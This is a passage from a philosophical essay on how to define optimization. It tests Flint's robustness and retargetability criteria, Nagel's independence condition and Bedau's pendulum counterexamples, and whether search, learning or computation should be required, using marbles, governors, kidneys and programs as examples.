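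The bar's figure comes from the 69 joules per kelvin of entropy it loses to the air. The tree's figure is a rough estimate of the entropy the atoms lose when carbon dioxide and water become wood and oxygen.

Flint treats the tree as an intermediate case of retargetability. To change the shape of its leaves, he says, someone would have to alter the genetic code in all of its cells at once. That is true of a grown tree, but every tree starts as a single fertilized cell, and altering the DNA in that cell would change all the leaves. How retargetable a tree is therefore depends on when the change is made.

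### Where the scales disagree

The bar scores more than 10²² times as high as the ball on narrowing, even though both merely settle. Most of the difference comes from size. A bar twice as heavy loses twice as much entropy, but it isn't a better optimizer in any other way. The scale also gives odd results for a bar that starts colder than the room. It reaches room temperature just as reliably, but it gains entropy as it warms, so it ends with more microstates available than at the start.

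These figures depend on how we count states, as they did for the gas. But even with an agreed count, the amount of narrowing wouldn't distinguish Flint's two valleys. The robot gets the ball to the same place, so the ball's own position and speed narrow by the same amount.

Robustness separates the valleys, but it gives a less clear result for the iron bar, which can lose a piece of a size that might disable the robot's computer. The robot can deal with a barrier that would stop the ball, but it may not survive a scratch on a circuit board that would make no difference to the bar.

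There is also a tradeoff between retargetability and robustness. A change that gives a system a new target is a disturbance that keeps it from returning to the old one. So the easier a system is to retarget, the more ways there are to divert it from its current target.

Engineers can reduce this conflict without removing it. Computer memory with error correction automatically repairs a single flipped bit, so a stray particle of radiation is unlikely to change the robot's goal. The robot's owner can still change the goal by rewriting those bits in the normal way. The robot is then robust against most accidents and easy to retarget, but only because its designers decided which changes it should resist.

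In 2026, a LessWrong user answering a question about optimizers used robustness as the only criterion, saying that things are more "optimizer-like" the more successfully they converge on a target from any starting condition and past any obstacle. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, always plays to win. A language model trained only to continue text is less of an optimizer, because a different opening prompt can lead it to do something completely different. The asker agreed that this felt more like a question of degree than a binary one.

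The language model's sensitivity to its prompt makes it less robust. If some prompts make the model pursue a result persistently, the same sensitivity also makes it more retargetable, since a few words are then enough to change the result. Saying that optimization comes in degrees doesn't settle whether this sensitivity makes the model more or less of an optimizer.

### Water flowing downhill

The idea that optimization requires retargetability had come up earlier on LessWrong, in an argument about water. A commenter, Tim Tyler, held that water flowing downhill is an optimization process and that it optimizes entropy. The laws of physics are reversible at small scales and would allow water to flow uphill, so the reason it flows downhill is statistical.

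The person who had asked wasn't persuaded. A country's rising output doesn't show that the country is optimizing it. In their view, an optimization problem starts with an objective and then looks for the best solution, whereas Tyler had watched what the water did and supplied an objective afterwards.

A third commenter thought that this criticism would also rule out natural selection and rational choice, since biologists work out an organism's fitness by counting its surviving offspring, and economists infer people's preferences from their choices. This commenter suggested that water differs from both because it lacks *retargetability*. When a change in the environment alters which traits are fit, natural selection takes a population in a new direction by the same mechanism. Someone who acquires new tastes makes different choices by the same kind of reasoning. It is harder to imagine changing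 what "downhill" means for water.

The commenter did allow an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath. The balls still only roll and lose energy, but the commenter might agree to call this optimization because someone can change where they come to rest by moving the magnets. Tyler replied that flowing water can already find low points on surfaces of any shape, and asked for evidence that this retargetability was a standard requirement.

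Tyler makes a good point about surfaces, since a farmer who digs a ditch retargets water much as someone who moves a magnet retargets an iron ball. Flint's version of retargetability avoids this problem because it depends on how small the change can be, and a ditch isn't microscopic. By the same measure, his marble is not very retargetable. Tilting a round bowl 20 cm across and 5 cm deep by one degree moves its lowest point by only about 2 mm, so a microscopic tilt moves it only a microscopic distance.

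But natural selection, one of the commenter's main examples of a retargetable process, is a difficult case if the change has to be small. Redirecting a population may take a change in climate or the arrival of a new predator, which are much larger changes than digging a ditch. Natural selection therefore does well by the commenter's standard, which is whether one mechanism can serve many ends, but badly by Flint's, which is how small a change is enough to switch between them.

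### A bowl with a latch

Even a marble can easily satisfy Flint's version. Suppose the bottom of a bowl is a small trapdoor held shut by a light latch. While it is shut, a marble released anywhere in the bowl comes to rest on the trapdoor. If someone opens the latch, the marble rolls down, drops through the hole and settles at the lowest point of a second bowl, below and slightly to one side.

Opening the latch might take a thousandth of the energy the marble loses on its way down, and a single bit in a computer's memory could control an electric latch. Once the latch is open, the system converges just as robustly on a different target, because the marble still gets there from anywhere in the upper bowl and still recovers from being pushed. By Flint's definition, the bowl with a latch is highly retargetable. Yet the marble rolls exactly as it did before, and it is hard to believe that adding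 a latch turns a poor example of optimization into a good one.

If opening the latch replaces one system with another, so does changing the robot's memory. In both cases, we can include the latch or the memory in the description of the system. We then have a single system with two basins, and a small push moves it from one to the other.

Another reply is that the latch offers only one alternative, while a robot could take the ball almost anywhere. This suggests counting the targets a system can be set to reach, but a falling marble can have many targets too. If a marble falls through ten levels of gates that send it left or right, and one light lever sets the gates on each level, the ten levers can direct it to any of 1,024 cups.

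Someone could also accept the result, as the commenter who thought of the magnets might, and say that a tunable arrangement of bowls is an optimizer but a plain bowl isn't. This is consistent, but the classification then depends on a latch that may stay shut the whole time the marble is rolling.

Retargetability seems to measure how easily someone can control or redirect a system, more than how strongly the system optimizes. This is still useful to know because, as Flint notes, if we can find small changes that make a system's target match our own goals, we can move between basins. The robot is unusual because it is both highly retargetable and robust, getting the ball past barriers whatever destination it has. The marble among the gates is easy to redirect, but a twig in its path would stop it. Requiring both properties would exclude the bowl with a latch, and probably also the grown tree,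 which Flint wants to include.

### Weighing one disturbance against another

If retargetability measures something else, the case for degrees rests mainly on robustness. Flint proposes measuring robustness by counting dimensions, and by that count the marble is surprisingly robust. A 10-gram glass marble contains about 3 × 10²³ atoms, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. Warming the marble slightly changes nearly all of these numbers, but the marble still rolls to the bottom, so it is robust along more than 10²⁴ dimensions. Flint regards it as fragile because he is thinking of changes that people would notice, such as adding a barrier or turning the ball into a cube.

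To compare systems, we need to say how much each disturbance matters. One way is to weight it by how often it happens:

robustness = total probability of the disturbances that the system recovers from

Suppose 90% of the disturbances in a valley are nudges to the ball, 9% are barriers, and 1% are memory errors that would reverse a robot's goal. A ball with no robot recovers from the nudges and is unaffected by memory errors, so it scores 0.91. Adding a robot that can get the ball past barriers raises the score to 0.99. In another valley, with 75% nudges, 5% barriers and 20% memory errors, adding the same robot makes the system less robust, lowering its score from 0.95 to 0.80.

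A defender can answer that other measures of strength also depend on conditions. Engineers rate a bridge for particular loads and winds, and we can still call it strong. This is a fair reply, but it means that "the ball is a weak optimizer" is incomplete until someone specifies the disturbances.

Weights are unnecessary when one system recovers from every change that another does, and from others too, because it is then more robust on any weighting. A deep bowl is more robust in this sense than a shallow one of the same width, because it takes a harder push to get the marble over the rim. Flint's two valleys nearly fit this pattern, but the changes that reverse the robot's goal are an exception.

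### A scale without a threshold

A scale can rank the ball below the robot and still leave open whether the ball counts as an optimizer. Someone who denies that it does may accept every comparison and say that the ball is below the threshold for optimization.

Many useful words have no exact threshold. Doctors treat high blood pressure even though any cut-off is partly a matter of convention and can change with its purpose. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* treats the word "agent" similarly. It recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to consider a given system as one.

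The essay draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics instead. Critics objected that the intentional stance works even for a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is. *7.2 Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett responded by requiring that the intentional stance be needed to predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail. It isn't needed for a lectern, because the physical stance works just as well.

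The ball fails this test for the same reason. Its position, its speed and the shape of the valley are enough to predict where it will go. Predicting the robot's behavior from physics would require knowing the state of its circuits, but anyone who knows its goal can predict that the ball will end up on the far side of the barrier. Dennett's test is about beliefs and desires, so the ball could fail it and still be optimizing, but the example shows how a graded view can place something at zero.

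Flint's scale also has a zero, where his example of a satellite belongs. The ball returns to the bottom after a push, so it is above zero and counts as optimizing on Flint's account. But his scale provides no basis for setting a higher threshold that would exclude the ball.

### Whether the difference is one of kind

Bedau rejects the search for a scale because he holds that the difference between a system that has a goal and one that only behaves as if it had one is "fundamentally qualitative". He says that people who try to define goal-directed systems by their behaviour look for quantities, such as the number of independent variables governing a system or the complexity of its causal links. To support his view, he describes a series of increasingly elaborate pendulums, none of which seems any more goal-directed than a simple one. He thinks that what they lack is value to someone or something.

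Bedau claims that we can keep adding complexity to a pendulum indefinitely and never reach a goal-directed system. His argument is therefore more than the familiar puzzle about how many grains make a heap, since everyone agrees that enough grains make a heap and the only difficulty is saying how many.

This counts heavily against complexity as the measure, but less against robustness. The parts Bedau adds make the pendulum's behaviour harder to trace without helping it overcome new kinds of obstacle, whereas Flint's robot does help with new obstacles. Someone could consistently say that the more elaborate pendulums are no stronger as optimizers than the first.

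A defender of Bedau could change the example to meet this reply. If we made the bowl 10 kilometres wide, the marble would recover from enormous displacements, but it would still look like a marble in a bowl. The robot can handle more varied obstacles, such as a wall, a ditch or a patch of mud. But we could supply that variety without a robot by fitting the valley with a thousand simple devices that each deal with one obstacle. It is doubtful that such a valley has a goal. It seems more natural to say that it is better at getting the ball down, which is all Flint's claim about degrees requires. Bedau's objection is therefore more damaging to a scale of goal-directedness than to a scale of optimization.

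Some biologists argue that even goal-directedness comes in degrees. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that every goal-directed thing is directed by a larger physical structure, which they call a *field*. A spreading nutrient directs a bacterium, and gravity directs a ball. The thing must also have some freedom to depart from the path the field sets and then return to it. A ball rolling down a funnel has this freedom because bumps can knock it sideways, so they call it "to some degree teleological", meaning goal-directed. In a tube barely wider than the ball, the ball can hardly deviate and is no longer teleological.

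Babcock and McShea argue against a distinction of kind drawn by the biologist Ernst Mayr. He separated processes that only follow natural laws, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, from those controlled by a built-in program, such as the development of an organism. His distinction would put the ball and the metal bar in the first group and the robot and the tree in the second, which is where many people want them. But Babcock and McShea show why a program isn't enough with the example of a car that has no sensors. The car could store every turn of the wheel and touch of the brake for many routes fixed in advance. It would have a program, but if a pothole knocked it to one side, it would never correct its course.

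Babcock and McShea's own scale doesn't give the ranking Flint wants either. A rough funnel knocks the ball about more than a smooth one, which gives the ball more of this sideways freedom and so seems to make it more goal-directed. But the bumps add no robustness, and they might trap the ball. Babcock and McShea also distinguish sideways freedom from *autonomous* freedom, which comes from structures inside the thing itself. A ball has almost none, a tick has some, and a human adult has far more. Autonomous freedom would separate the ball from the robot, but it measures where a system's behaviour comes from, not how reliably the system reaches a target.

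The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a different measure in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He would allow talk of thoughts and wants only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. He thinks this explains why it seems wrong to say that a thermostat thinks or wants, and he accepts that it makes the justification a matter of degree. By this measure, the valley with the robot clearly ranks above the one where the ball rolls back by itself. The ball's returns to the bottom already have something in common, since gravity pulls it down and friction slows it each time. When the robot lifts the ball over a wall, drags it out of mud and carries it round a ditch, the movements have little in common except where the ball ends up.

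## Nagel's independence condition and Bedau's pendulums

A scale of robustness ranks the marble low but doesn't exclude it. Nagel thought he could exclude it by looking at how the variables that disturb a system relate to those that correct the disturbance. Bedau tested six versions of this proposal, mostly on pendulums, and rejected them all. None of the six mentions minds or wants, so someone could add any of them to Flint's definition.

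### Control by error

The proposal came out of cybernetics. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted a scientific use for the word "purpose" that fitted machines as well as animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

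Behaviour is purposeful on their account if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards a ship qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't heading for any final condition, even though someone made the clock for a purpose. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under *negative feedback*, in which the difference between the present state and the final one controls what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog has a purpose but no feedback, since the strike is over too quickly for the snake to correct it by sight.

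The marble seems to fit the description of feedback, since the bowl's push, the −k·x term in the marble's equation, is a correction proportional to the error. The marble also needs friction to settle, much as feedback needs damping. Rosenblueth and colleagues warn that a machine with poorly damped feedback can overshoot by more each time. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

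An earlier step in their classification excludes the marble. Only *active* behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful. In *passive* behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object, the energy comes from whatever acted on the object. The marble is passive because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. This test is nearly the same as the earlier rule about where the energy for a recovery comes from, which let in the candle flame.

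### Why the marble passes the behavioural tests

Philosophers who took up the idea mostly ignored energy and relied on plasticity and persistence. Bedau restates both in terms of forces. *Deflecting* forces move a system away from its goal state, and *restoring* forces return it. The system is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction. It is persistent if, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces. In the regulation of water in the blood, drinking and sweating are deflecting forces, and the kidneys and muscles provide the restoring forces.

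A marble in a bowl has both marks, and so does a damped pendulum in gusty wind. *Teleology* (Tugby, 2024) traces the pendulum example to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* by Taylor, an early critic of the cybernetic account. Bedau also includes a frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is a steady swing, but this seems to be a mistake. That pendulum isn't persistent, because a push permanently changes the width of its swing.

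Nagel also gave a more formal definition, which Tugby sets out. Let G be the goal state, and let A, B and C be the parts whose states determine whether the system is in G. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the others stayed as they were. The system is *directively organized* if, after a primary variation, its parts change so that it stays in G or returns to it. The wider the range of primary variations it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

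Nagel saw that a ball in a bowl passes these tests, so he added a condition from earlier work by Gerd Sommerhoff. The variables that control the system must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that, within certain limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 1980) calls Nagel's requirements reasonable. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) finds the independence condition "somewhat obscure" but explains that Nagel wanted it to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law.

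The pendulum shows what he had in mind. If a bob of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force pulling it back along its arc is:

F = mg sin θ

Under Earth's gravity, the restoring force on a 100-gram pendulum bob at 10 degrees must be about 0.17 newtons, so the displacement and the restoring force aren't independent. By contrast, how fast a kidney removes water at a particular blood concentration depends on how the kidney works, and no law of physics or chemistry fixes that rate.

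### Independent variables and restoring forces

Nagel's condition doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers six readings, labelled S1 to S6.

The simplest version (S1) requires at least two independent variables of any kind. He thinks this excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, which only gravity governs. But a *rubber pendulum*, whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature, has two independent variables, because temperature doesn't depend on gravity. So does a *balloon pendulum*, which hangs beneath a balloon that rises and sinks with the air pressure. Gravity is about 0.3% weaker 10 kilometres up, so the force on the bob varies slightly. Neither change plausibly gives a pendulum a goal.

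These examples are less artificial than they look, because nearly every real pendulum has a length, mass or air resistance that varies independently of gravity. A marble in a bowl also meets Nagel's independence condition if the bowl floats on a pond and waves rock it.

S1 may not exclude even an ideal pendulum. To predict its swing, we need to know its angle and speed, and any angle is compatible with any speed. If these count as variables that govern the pendulum, it has two independent ones.

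The next reading (S2) requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. The rubber and balloon pendulums fail because only gravity brings the bob back. The regulation of water in the blood passes because the kidneys and the muscles both contribute. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it also passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the same place. Adding a magnet doesn't seem to give the pendulum a goal either. S2 also appears to exclude a steam engine that regulates its speed with a single valve, though Nagel counted such an engine as goal-directed.

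A third reading (S3) requires the restoring variables to be independent but coordinated, since the magnetic pendulum may fail because its two forces don't work together. S3 excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles as Nagel described them. Each responds only to the water in the blood, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and magnetism. Bedau adds that some complicated equilibrium systems satisfy S3, so the condition is too broad as well as too narrow.

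Real mammals coordinate their responses better than this simplified example suggests. Cells in the brain sense how concentrated the blood is and control both thirst and a hormone that acts on the kidneys. This coordination would rescue the blood example, but S3 would still exclude anything with only one restoring variable, such as the engine with its valve.

### Deflecting and restoring forces that match

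A fourth reading (S4) requires the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring ones. It is closest to Nagel's own explanation of why a pendulum isn't goal-directed. Bedau says it excludes all the pendulums discussed so far, because the forces that disturb a pendulum and the forces that restore it are equal and opposite at each moment.

He rejects S4 because it also excludes real goal-directed systems. A persistent system works by matching its restoring forces to the deflecting ones. If the two were independent, the kidneys might remove a lot of water from a dehydrated animal's blood. Andrew Woodfield had already made this objection to Nagel.

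The claim that a pendulum's forces always balance is wrong, though. If a gust pushes on a bob that is hanging straight down, no restoring force acts along its path at that moment, and the bob accelerates. The forces balance only when a steady wind holds the bob out at an angle. The laws of mechanics connect the restoring force to the bob's displacement, not to the force of the wind.

If we treat displacement as the deflecting variable, S4 is more promising than it first appears, because it excludes the pendulum but keeps the kidneys. Nagel's condition is about values at the same moment, and a pendulum's angle fixes the force on it immediately. The kidneys, however, take most of an hour to respond fully to a large drink of water, and meanwhile the same concentration of water in the blood can occur with many different rates of removal. The concentration and the rate match over a longer period,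 as persistence requires, but at any one moment they are independent within limits.

But the kidneys then meet the condition because they are slow. A regulator that corrected every error instantly would count as goal-directed only if it were made slower. Delay is an odd thing to require, since it is usually a defect in a control system.

### The Watt governor and the shattered bowl

Nagel replied to Woodfield with an amended condition (S5), which requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a nearly constant speed.

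The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. As 507 Movements' *Movement 161* explains, the balls swing outwards when the engine speeds up. This raises a slide that partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens wider.

In a simple governor, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle depends on the length of the arm, L, and the rate at which the spindle turns, ω:

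cos θ = g/(ω²L)

If the arms are 30 cm long, they settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute and at about 52 degrees when it makes 70.

In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel considers what happens if someone disconnects the governor from the engine. Then "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms", because no law of nature links the two. Speed and spread match only when the governor is connected to the engine. Nagel adds that if a law of nature did link them, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

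Bedau applies the same test to the marble. If we shatter the bowl or slice off its sides, nothing brings the marble back after a push. The bowl's structure produced the balance, just as the connection to the engine did for the governor. He concludes that the marble satisfies S5.

Nagel could reply that the marble's return follows from gravity and the shape of the bowl alone. But the governor's behaviour also follows from the laws of mechanics once we know how its parts fit together. The formula for the position of its arms contains only gravity, a length and a rate of turning. Both the marble and the engine need a particular arrangement of parts, as well as the laws, to return to their usual states.

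A better reply to the shattered bowl is that shattering it isn't equivalent to disconnecting the governor. After we disconnect the governor, both variables can still take many values, since the engine can run at any speed while someone sets the arms at any angle. In a bowl 20 cm across and 5 cm deep, gravity pulls a 10-gram marble down the slope with a force of about 0.03 newtons when the marble is 3 cm from the middle. On a flat floor among the broken pieces, there is no restoring force wherever the marble is. Shattering the bowl therefore removes the force rather than making it independent of the marble's position.

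A flexible bowl makes a better counterexample. We can bend it so that the slope at 3 cm is steep, gentle, or even tilted outwards. The force on the marble at that distance can take many values until we fix the bowl's shape. Bedau's conclusion seems right, even though his example doesn't establish it.

The one remaining difference between the governor and the bowl is that the steam valve moves whenever the engine's speed changes, while the bowl keeps the same shape as the marble rolls back. We could strengthen S5 by requiring a second part whose changes compensate for changes in the first. This would fit Nagel's account of directive organization and exclude the marble, even in the flexible bowl. It would also exclude the magnetic pendulum, because its magnet does not change.

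But a gas reaching equilibrium can satisfy the stronger condition. Suppose a tube with a tap joins two chambers of gas at the same temperature. When the tap is closed, each chamber can have any pressure, whatever the pressure in the other. When it is open, the pressures become equal. If someone then pumps more gas into the left chamber, the pressure on the right rises until the two match again. The pressures are independent except for the balance the system brings about, and a change in one chamber compensates for a change in the other. Since the gas takes time to flow, the pressures are also independent at a single moment, within limits. This arrangement therefore passes every test in the strengthened version of S5.

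### Independence relative to known laws

Nagel could still exclude the two chambers by pointing out that a known law makes gas flow from higher pressure to lower. This requires him to distinguish laws of nature from relations that result from how a particular system is organized. He accepted that the distinction depends on what scientists know. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023) quotes his admission that the pendulum isn't goal-directed relative to Newtonian mechanics, but that before Newton its behaviour "might very well have counted as goal-directed".

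Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that Nagel saw nothing unacceptable in this. Nagel had already raised the issue in 1961, when he noted that physicists before Newton regarded the descent of bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed. He thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and other systems always has an objective basis.

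Babcock argues that knowledge of laws shouldn't make this difference. Suppose biologists discovered a law that predicted almost exactly how microbes move towards food. The microbes would seem more mechanical and less mysterious, but they would behave just as they did before. On Babcock's view, they would still be as goal-directed as ever.

This is a bigger problem for a definition of optimization like Flint's, which is meant to describe a physical process. If independence is relative to known laws, a marble in a bowl could have stopped being an optimizing system when Newton published his theory.

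### Complicated causes

A final reading (S6) requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. The reading excludes the marble but includes a guided missile, a woodpecker looking for grubs and the regulation of water in the blood.

Bedau answers Nagel's condition with an absurd machine. A steel bob hangs from a balloon by a rubber band and swings above an electromagnet. The whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A waterfall outside the chamber drives a generator that powers the magnet. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the chamber's temperature, which determines the length of the rubber band. Bedau says that none of this gives the pendulum a goal.

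Most of these additions don't count against S6 because they don't come between the bob's displacement and its correction. The traffic changes the length of the rubber band, but neither the traffic nor the waterfall responds to where the bob is. When something pushes the bob aside, the magnet still pulls on it directly. The example shows that complicated surroundings don't give a pendulum a goal, but it provides little evidence about systems in which the correction itself is indirect.

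A fairer test would be a pendulum with a light sensor that detects when the bob is off centre and switches on a motor to bring it back. The error then affects the correction through a chain of separate parts, much as in the target-seeking torpedo, and it no longer seems obvious that the device has no goal. Bedau would still deny that it has one unless its behaviour was valuable to someone or something, but that is a different objection from the one his machine was supposed to illustrate.

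### Later defences of Nagel

Tugby suggests that requiring negative feedback could support Nagel's condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables aren't independent. He describes such systems as having something like a sensor and returning part of their output as input. Pendulums and balls in bowls, he says, are clearly not feedback mechanisms. That is true if the error has to pass through a sensor, but if feedback only means that a correction depends on the error, the marble's equation already includes feedback.

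The requirement of a sensor also has borderline cases. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell describes a regulator for clockwork in which a ball whirls inside a circular case. When the mechanism runs too fast, the ball presses against the case, and the friction slows it down. The same ball detects the excess speed and corrects it, so it is hard to say whether this is a sensor connected to a brake or just a brake.

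Tugby also reports the philosopher Justin Garson's explanation that a ball is the same all the way through, while clearly goal-directed systems have distinct parts that do different jobs. This is a fair description of the ball, but the system also includes the bowl, which does a different job. Babcock interprets Nagel similarly, contrasting the ball with a homing torpedo whose jets can act independently of each other.

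Neither Tugby nor Babcock thinks an account of goal-directedness has to exclude the ball. Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the ball is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile. Babcock, who has also argued in joint work with McShea that goal-directedness comes in degrees, calls the ball "barely" teleological.

This answer avoids Bedau's counterexamples instead of refuting them. Each one depends on the judgement that a pendulum has no goal, so any condition that gives a goal to a pendulum with a magnet or a rubber band must be wrong. Someone who thinks the simple pendulum already has a goal, to a very small degree, has no reason to reject the condition on these grounds. Okasha points out that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they could already recognize most goal-directed processes, and tested their definitions against these judgements. He doubts that they were entitled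 to assume that goal-directedness is an objective scientific property.

### From goals to optimization

Those judgements are even less reliable as evidence about optimization, because a process can optimize without having a goal. Okasha says Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that evolution itself is goal-directed, although evolution produces goal-directed organisms. But Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process. Similarly, the magnetic pendulum comes to rest where the sum of its gravitational and magnetic energy is lowest. We can say it minimizes this energy and still agree with Bedau that the magnet hasn't given it a goal.

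His arguments about the structure of systems do apply to optimization. Adding independent variables or restoring forces won't separate optimizers from things that merely settle, for the same reason it didn't separate kidneys from pendulums. Requiring two restoring forces even classifies Flint's examples the wrong way round. It excludes his square-root program, which has only one kind of correction, and includes a ball in a valley if someone puts a magnet under the lowest point.

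S5 includes the program, because the code, not a law of nature, determines how each correction depends on x. But it also seems to include a bead in thick oil on a wire shaped like (x² − 2)². The shape of the wire determines how the force depends on the bead's position, and someone could have bent the wire differently. The bead and the program follow nearly the same equation, so a condition about how error and correction are related can hardly distinguish them.

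Requiring a separate part that registers the error worked best among the exclusions based on dissipation. It also distinguishes the program from the bead on the wire, because only the program works from a copy of x. This may well be a good condition for having a goal, but it is less convincing as a condition for optimization, since engineers used to solve equations with analog computers, whose voltages settle at the answer. Someone who wanted the square root of two could use the bead and wire in the same way and read the answer off a ruler.

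## Requiring search, learning or benefit

If the square-root program optimizes but the bead on its wire does not, the reason can't be how they settle. One could instead require an optimizer to search for its answer, to learn, or to benefit someone.

### Looking inside the system

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued that a definition of optimization should consider how a system works internally. He criticized definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. Under these definitions, his liver would count as optimizing his bank balance, because he would die and stop earning if it failed, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him richer. But a liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins, and it seems wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance.

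Flint answers in *The ground of optimization* that the optimizing system is the person together with the whole economy, not any one organ. This answers the objection about the liver, but it doesn't give Filan a way to detect mesa-optimization, which he and Chantiel both wanted. Filan hoped to detect it from the code before anyone ran it.

Filan counts gradient ascent as an optimization algorithm because he can see from its rule that each step improves the objective a little. The same reason applies to a bead in thick oil, since anyone who knows its equation can see that it only moves downhill. Filan never claimed to have a finished definition. In a later review he said he knew of none that avoided his counterexamples, though he still regarded agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works.

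Ngo also wanted to define optimization by the computation a system performs. This would exclude the ball and the gas, since neither computes anything in the ordinary sense. But he conceded that his first version of the idea also excluded evolution. In natural selection, mutations happen without anything working out which ones would help, and some organisms leave more offspring than others.

In another LessWrong discussion, about goal-directedness, one participant held that two systems with the same behaviour must be equally goal-directed. The other disagreed and gave the example of AlphaGo, which searches through many possible continuations of a game and picks a move that does well in many of them. One part of it, the value network, judges positions without looking ahead. The network still plays very well by itself, but it does not search. An observer might not be able to tell from the moves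 whether the full system or the value network alone was playing, but knowing would help to predict what happens in unfamiliar positions.

This is a good reason to care about search, but a weaker reason to include it in the definition of optimization. Both versions of the program choose moves that tend to win. If only one optimizes, we need another word for what the value network does.

Inspecting a system's workings is also hard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) notes that detecting goals inside an AI system means probing for objectives that nobody has specified. One commenter on Filan's post went further and argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand a system well enough. Bubbles in boiling water grow, split, merge and travel, and might look alive to someone who didn't know the physics. Filan replied that some algorithms he fully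 understands, such as one for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, still seem to him to optimize. His reply seems right, since people who understand how the square-root program works still call it an optimization algorithm.

### What counts as a search

In the most demanding sense, a system searches if it represents several alternatives, scores them and picks one. The marble doesn't do this, but neither does Flint's program, which holds one estimate at a time and never compares candidates.

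We could relax the requirement so that a system searches if it moves through possible answers towards better ones. The program then qualifies, and so does the marble, which moves through possible resting places towards lower ones. The objection that the marble's positions aren't possible answers to anything is about what the positions represent, not about searching.

A third option is to count trial and error as optimization, where a process produces variations and keeps some of them. This includes evolution, but also some very simple physics. Vadlamani, Xiao and Yablonovitch (2020), in *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization*, describe how the atoms in a slowly cooling metal settle into a low-energy arrangement. The atoms mostly move towards lower energy, but heat occasionally knocks them out of a poor arrangement. Programmers copy this process in a standard optimization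 method called *simulated annealing*.

A marble can do the same in a tray with many hollows if someone shakes the tray. The jolts throw it out of shallow hollows more easily than out of deep ones. Suppose two hollows have the same shape, but one is deeper by three times the typical energy of a jolt. If the shaking acts like heat, the marble spends about 20 times as long in the deeper one. If the shaking gradually weakens, the marble will probably end up there. So a marble in a smooth bowl doesn't search only because finding the bottom of a smooth bowl requires no search.

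A gas in an insulated box isn't searching even in this sense, because it passes through an enormous number of arrangements without tending to keep any of them over the others.

One commenter on Filan's post proposed a test that doesn't mention search. An optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and be more likely to act in ways that raise some objective. A bottle cap fails because it senses nothing. A liver senses the blood but not its owner's bank account, so it could be optimizing only the blood. The commenter was less sure about bubbles, which might count as optimizing for low pressure if we said they had the option of going another way. The marble raises the same difficulty. A different push would send it somewhere else, but we wouldn't normally call that an option, so the test works only if we already know which systems have options.

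Abram Demski suggests in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimizer" for both selection, which means examining many candidates and keeping a good one, and control, which means steering a single course of events as it unfolds, as a thermostat does. The original work on mesa-optimization considered only selection, and Demski doubts that this was obviously the right choice. Requiring search would exclude control, including the target-seeking torpedoes that cybernetics used as its model of purpose.

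### Solving a problem in one pass

Wentworth raised the opposite kind of problem for Flint, a case of optimization without convergence. He imagined a program that finds the lowest point of a function by algebra. Given 2x² − 12x + 7, for example, it computes the slope, 4x − 12, sets it to zero and gets x = 12/4, or 3. Computer scientists would call this solving an optimization problem. But if someone changes the 12 to 20 just before the division, the program reports 5 and doesn't correct the error.

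Flint agreed that his definition doesn't match ordinary usage here. If someone flips a bit during a one-pass method for solving equations, the error grows, whereas a method that repeatedly improves an estimate will remove it. He added that practical software mostly relies on repeated improvement because the one-pass methods are numerically unstable. Even the quadratic formula requires a square root, which computers usually find by successive approximation. He said he was mainly interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target, and that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them.

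Another commenter tried to fit the one-pass program into the definition. The memory cell for the answer can start with any number but always ends with 3, so the basin is all numbers and the target set contains only 3. Wentworth answered that by this reasoning every program that produces an output would be an optimizer. A program that just prints 3 would optimize as much as one that calculates it.

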